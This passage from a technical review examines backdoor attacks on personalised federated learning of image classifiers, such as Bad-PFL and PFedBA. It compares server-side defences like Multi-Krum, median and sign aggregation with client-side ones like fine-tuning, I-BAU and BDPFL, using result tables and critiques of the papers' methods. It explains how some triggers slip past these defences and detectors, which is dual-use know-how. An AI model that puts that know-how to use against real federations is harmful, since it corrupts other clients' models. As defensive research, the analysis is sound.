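To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run a federation in which nobody poisons anything. The attacker's clients would train honestly but still build the best trigger they can from the models they receive. Testers would then apply that trigger to the other clients' images. Fan and colleagues don't report this test. For FedRep on CIFAR-10, their results fill three of the four cells needed:

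| Federation | Hand-made trigger | Trigger fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 10% to 11% | Not measured |
| Poisoned | 12.8% to 28.4% | 98.0% |

The effect of poisoning on Bad-PFL's ASR is the difference between the two cells in the last column. If the missing figure were 15%, poisoning would account for 83 points, and Bad-PFL would be a backdoor in the usual sense. If it were 90%, poisoning would add only 8 points.

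The test with one malicious client comes closest to this control. Cutting the number of malicious clients from ten to one lowered the ASR by only about four points, if the 94.0% is for FedRep. This suggests that Bad-PFL depends much less on poisoning than the older attacks. But one client still submits about a hundred poisoned updates over 1,000 rounds, which could be enough to plant a lasting backdoor, so this test can't replace one with no malicious clients.

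*Lurking in the shadows* reports ASRs for PFedBA of 6.6% to 8.3% on CIFAR-10 for the same five methods trained without an attack. These figures would settle the question only if the trigger had been fitted to those clean models. A trigger fitted to a poisoned model, or not optimised at all, could easily fail on a clean model even if a better trigger for that model existed.

*Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* reports that common personalised methods are more vulnerable than centrally trained models to adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another, and that a malicious client can use its own model to craft them against its peers. This gives some reason to expect a high figure in the missing cell and makes the adversarial explanation more plausible. It does not show how much of Bad-PFL's 98.0% that explanation accounts for, because an adversarial example can count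 as successful if it causes any mistake, whereas the ASR counts only predictions of the target label.

Bad-PFL's results show that a malicious participant can make other clients' FedRep models predict a label of its choice almost every time. Without the control, they don't show whether this happens because a planted backdoor gets past FedRep's private heads or because the trigger would work without poisoning. The harm to those clients is the same either way, but the cause matters more to whoever runs the server. If no poisoning is needed, an attacker could train honestly and send only ordinary updates, and the server would have nothing to detect.

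## Defences added to personalised training

Private heads and private BN layers were designed for accuracy and protect clients as a side effect. Operators can also add deliberate defences. The server can filter the updates it receives, or the client can clean its final model. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) combines the two kinds, arguing that outlier detection and robust aggregation work against attacks that change a model a lot, while backdoor removal works against attacks that change it only a little. The paper's adaptive attacks broke existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one.

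### Four ways to combine updates

Fan and colleagues replaced the server's plain average with four other rules:

- **Clipping** in these tests caps each weight separately, at 1, whereas norm clipping shrinks the update as a whole.
- **Multi-Krum** adds up the squared distances between each update and its neighbours, keeps the updates with the lowest totals and averages them. Plain Krum keeps only one.
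- **Median** takes the middle value of each weight across the clients.
- **Sign aggregation** averages the updates but keeps only the direction of each change. The server then moves every weight up or down by 0.01.

Multi-Krum and the median both favour what most clients agree on, which is a problem when honest clients differ. Suppose that three of the ten clients in a round have many pictures of trucks and raise a weight that detects trucks. The attacker raises another weight, which detects the trigger, by half as much. The last column gives the sum of each client's squared distances to the other nine.

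| Clients | Change to truck weight | Change to trigger weight | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest clients with few trucks | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| One attacker | 0 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Three honest clients with many trucks | 1 | 0 | 7.25 |

If Multi-Krum keeps seven updates, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues, it accepts the attacker's update and rejects all three from the clients with trucks. The attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a seventh. The median stops the attacker because most clients left the trigger weight unchanged, but for the same reason it discards what the three clients learned about trucks.

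### Results with FedBN and FedRep

The table shows how the four rules performed on CIFAR-10. "Older attacks" is the mean ASR over the same six attacks as before, calculated from the paper's figures. Clean accuracy is from the Bad-PFL runs.

| Server rule | FedBN: older attacks | FedBN: Bad-PFL | FedBN: clean accuracy | FedRep: older attacks | FedRep: Bad-PFL | FedRep: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
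| Plain average | 42.6% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 19.6% | 98.0% | 80.3% |
| Clipping | 47.6% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 16.9% | 97.3% | 81.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 36.0% | 80.3% | 66.9% | 17.8% | 96.2% | 70.4% |
| Median | 38.6% | 50.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| Sign | 15.7% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 20.3% | 34.5% |

Only sign aggregation brought Bad-PFL's ASR close to that of a clean model, but it also ruined the models' accuracy. It moves every weight by 0.01 in every round, even when the weight is already less than 0.01 from its best value. Clients would probably do better training alone, which gave 48% accuracy on a skewed split of CIFAR-10 in Hussaini and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The low ASR is also weak evidence of security, because a model that barely recognises the target class will respond little to a trigger made from that class's features.

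In Fan and colleagues' results, the median reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across all seven attacks, and it lowered the mean ASR of the older attacks on FedBN by only four points. They nevertheless consider it the best of the four defences and write that it maintains accuracy in most cases.

With about one malicious client in ten, an attacker can usually shift the median only slightly. Bad-PFL still reached an ASR of 77.2% on FedRep under the median defence. This suggests that much of the attack's success comes from features the honest clients learn anyway rather than from poisoning, although the malicious updates had some influence.

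The table is also harder to trust because PGD-Bkd's ASR on FedBN rose from 54.8% with the plain average to 94.3% with clipping. This attack already keeps the total length of its change within 1, so a cap of 1 on each weight should have made almost no difference to it. The results may vary a lot between runs, and the paper gives no standard deviations for them.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, Multi-Krum lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 18 points. In Zhang and colleagues' FedAvg tests on CIFAR-10, the drop was about one point under BadNet and zero under DBA. Fan and colleagues write that their server keeps the five clients with the "highest distance scores", whereas Multi-Krum should keep those with the lowest. This may be only a wording error, but if the code does the same, the server kept the most unusual updates, and the drop of 7 to 18 points doesn't measure Multi-Krum's effect.

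### How many attackers Multi-Krum can handle

Multi-Krum's results also conflict between studies that used it in the normal way. Against DBA on MNIST, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.1% with Multi-Krum, while Zhang and colleagues measured 97.4%. The number of attackers may explain the difference, since three of the ten clients in each round were malicious in Zhu and colleagues' study and four of ten in Zhang and colleagues'. Krum's theoretical guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ updates when $f$ of them are malicious, so ten updates are enough for three attackers but not for four. Four similar malicious updates can also make one another look normal.

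Multi-Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which clients with non-IID data violate. This may be why a single black-box attacker got past it in the 2023 tests by Qin and colleagues. Stricter defences worked better in those tests but reduced clean accuracy. Norm clipping with a threshold of 1 had no effect on the Blended attack, while a threshold of 0.5 lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Plain Krum also lowered both, since it keeps only one client's update in each round.

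In the 2026 aircraft-engine tests by Mitra and colleagues, plain Krum was the only aggregator that kept the attack success rate reliably low. However, the four clients had similar data, so honest updates were probably more alike than they would be among 100 clients with different mixes of photographs.

### What a client can do alone

A client can't see other clients' updates but has clean data of its own, so the obvious defence is to keep training on that data after the federation finishes. In 2023, Qin and colleagues found that this had no effect on the Blended attack, even after 50 passes over the data. In 2025, Fan and colleagues found that 45 steps, or about three passes, removed most of the Neurotoxin backdoor from FedBN.

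They also tested two more elaborate methods. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy. I-BAU searches for small image changes that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them. The table gives the ASRs on CIFAR-10.

| Client's defence | FedBN: Neurotoxin | FedBN: Bad-PFL | FedRep: Neurotoxin | FedRep: Bad-PFL |
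|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 82.2% | 28.4% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 15 steps | 40.0% | 81.1% | 22.0% | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 45 steps | 18.4% | 80.1% | 16.2% | 97.0% |
| NAD | 52.4% | 76.2% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| I-BAU | 50.5% | 75.2% | 12.4% | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning probably failed in 2023 because the clients started from a different model than the FedBN clients did. They fine-tuned FedAvg's global model, whose layers had all trained together with the backdoor. The FedBN clients had private BN layers that had never adapted to the trigger, so the backdoor was already failing on about 40% of triggered images. Many of the remaining images may have been close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the model is enough to correct the prediction. The amount of training can't explain the 2023 failure, since 50 passes come to roughly 800 steps.

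The low poisoning rate may matter too. Qin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning tends to fail when poisoned images are rare, as theirs were. Min and colleagues found that at low poisoning rates a network can give triggered images much the same features as the target class. Clean training may then preserve those features because clean images of the target class share them. Both explanations are inferences, because the studies also used different networks and possibly different learning rates. Fine-tuning FedAvg and FedBN models after the same attack would show how much the private layers contribute.

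The trigger is clearly the main reason fine-tuning didn't work against Bad-PFL, because the models, data and number of steps were the same as for Neurotoxin. A client that trains on pictures of trucks keeps the truck features that the trigger imitates. I-BAU did better on FedRep, perhaps because it trains the model against small, deliberately misleading changes like Bad-PFL's trigger, but it still left an ASR of 76.6%.

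BAERASER tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to forget what it found. On FedRep, it left PFedBA with an ASR of 31.9% and Bad-PFL with 91.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to PFedBA's single fixed pattern, which is easier to reconstruct than a trigger that changes with every image. Two other attacks with image-specific triggers, Perdoor and IBA, kept ASRs of 84.1% and 79.0%. Simple-Tuning, which resets the head, left Bad-PFL at 88.8%.

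A client can use Neural Cleanse and STRIP to check for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that the model predicts after an unusually small change to the images. The target label's anomaly score was 5.8 for Neurotoxin and 4.9 for PFedBA, but only 2.2 for Bad-PFL, close to the average of 1.9 for other labels. STRIP blends each input with other images and measures the entropy of the predictions (how much they vary). Low entropy is suspicious because a trigger often keeps the prediction fixed. Clean images had an entropy of 0.92, compared with 0.13 for Neurotoxin's triggered images and 0.77 for Bad-PFL's. Both methods therefore give a much weaker warning for Bad-PFL, the attack that clients are least able to remove.

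### BDPFL

Zhu and colleagues designed BDPFL (2025) specifically for personalised training. As in Ditto, each client has one model that it exchanges with the server and another that it keeps. Instead of comparing their weights, BDPFL compares how the two models process the client's own images. It does this in three ways:

1. Each model learns from the correct labels and from the other model's predictions, which is called mutual distillation.
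2. The two models also learn to produce similar outputs in their intermediate layers. Layer $l$ gets a weight of $1/(1+cl)$, where $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls, because Zhu and colleagues expect deeper layers to carry more of a backdoor. At $c=1$, the first layer has a weight of 1/2 and the ninth 1/10.
3. In the full method, the models match heatmaps instead of raw intermediate outputs. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that led to a prediction, so matching them should discourage a model from focusing on a trigger.

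BDPFL could avoid the main weakness of Ditto's penalty, which pulls the client's copy of a weight towards the attacker's value even if that weight affects only triggered images. In BDPFL, such a weight has no effect on the clean images used for the comparison, so nothing pulls the client's copy towards the attacker's value. The paper doesn't make this argument, but one of its experiments is consistent with it. With mutual distillation and raw intermediate outputs, DBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 14.7%. Heatmaps lowered it to 2.5% and raised clean accuracy from 71.1% to 80.7%.

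The experiments used 100 clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and three attackers in every round. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale (an enlarged malicious update) | 55.9% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 57.0% | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| DBA | 81.6% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| BapFL | 63.9% | Not tested | 1.3% |
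| PFedBA | 100% | Not tested | 6.2% |

Clean accuracy under BDPFL was 80% to 86% in these tests, always higher than without a defence. The PFedBA result is the most notable because that attack fits its trigger to the model, and clean training tends to strengthen the trigger. A trigger fitted to the global model may transfer poorly to a personalised model that never copies the global weights.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four other triggers, including the Blended and SIG patterns from the 2023 study, and BDPFL kept the ASR of each below 4%. They did not test Bad-PFL, whose trigger would be harder to stop this way. The trigger's features appear in ordinary pictures of the target class, so the comparison on clean images would tend to preserve them in both models. They also didn't compare BDPFL with Ditto, FedBN or FedRep, so its advantage over ordinary personalisation is unknown.

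The BDPFL paper is inconsistent about how the method protects the personalised model. According to the text, deeper layers get less weight when knowledge passes from the global model to the personalised one. In the formulas and the algorithm, they get less weight when knowledge passes from the personalised model to the global one, and the personalised model matches the global model's heatmaps with full weight in every layer. Anyone reproducing the results would have to find out which version produced them.

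### pFedSAM

pFedSAM, by Zhang and colleagues, takes FedRep and changes how clients train the shared encoder. Each client still trains a private head first. It then looks for an encoder φ whose error stays low even after the worst small change ε to its weights:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ f_i(h_i,\ \phi+\epsilon)$$

In sharpness-aware minimisation, the client starts each step by moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the error fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The resulting encoder should be less sensitive to small changes, including those an attacker makes.

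It isn't obvious that flatness should stop a backdoor. The error in the formula is measured on clean images, which a backdoor barely affects. Making clean error less sensitive could even let an attacker change the model more without raising that error much. The experiments therefore matter more than the argument for flatness.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Ten clients took part in each round, including one malicious client for BadNet and four for DBA and BapFL. They excluded target-class images when calculating the ASR, so a clean model's ASR should be low.

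| Attack | Dataset | FedAvg | FedRep | pFedSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | MNIST | 97.0% | 35.9% | 14.5% |
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 31.9% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| DBA | MNIST | 100% | 21.7% | 12.1% |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| BapFL | MNIST | Not tested | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| BapFL | CIFAR-10 | Not tested | 53.1% | 40.9% |

pFedSAM beat FedRep in every test and had slightly higher clean accuracy as well. But wherever there is a FedAvg figure, switching to FedRep lowered the ASR by much more than adding sharpness-aware training did. Against BapFL, pFedSAM still let through 29% to 41% of triggered images.

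Adding Multi-Krum reduced BapFL's ASR to 3.7% on MNIST and 2.8% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues write that this lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That holds on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose by about two points, but on MNIST accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.5%. They didn't test FedRep with Multi-Krum, so sharpness-aware training may have contributed little to the improvement. Attackers may also be able to adapt, since Ye and colleagues reported that a modified BapFL survived Multi-Krum.

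The pFedSAM tests don't cover FedBN or any trigger built from natural features. Birhan and colleagues argued in February 2026 that existing defences assume triggers made of pixel patterns and fail against changes in the frequency domain, such as those in DCInject. pFedSAM makes no explicit assumption about what a trigger looks like, but to classify clean images, even a flatter encoder has to recognise the target-class features that Bad-PFL imitates.
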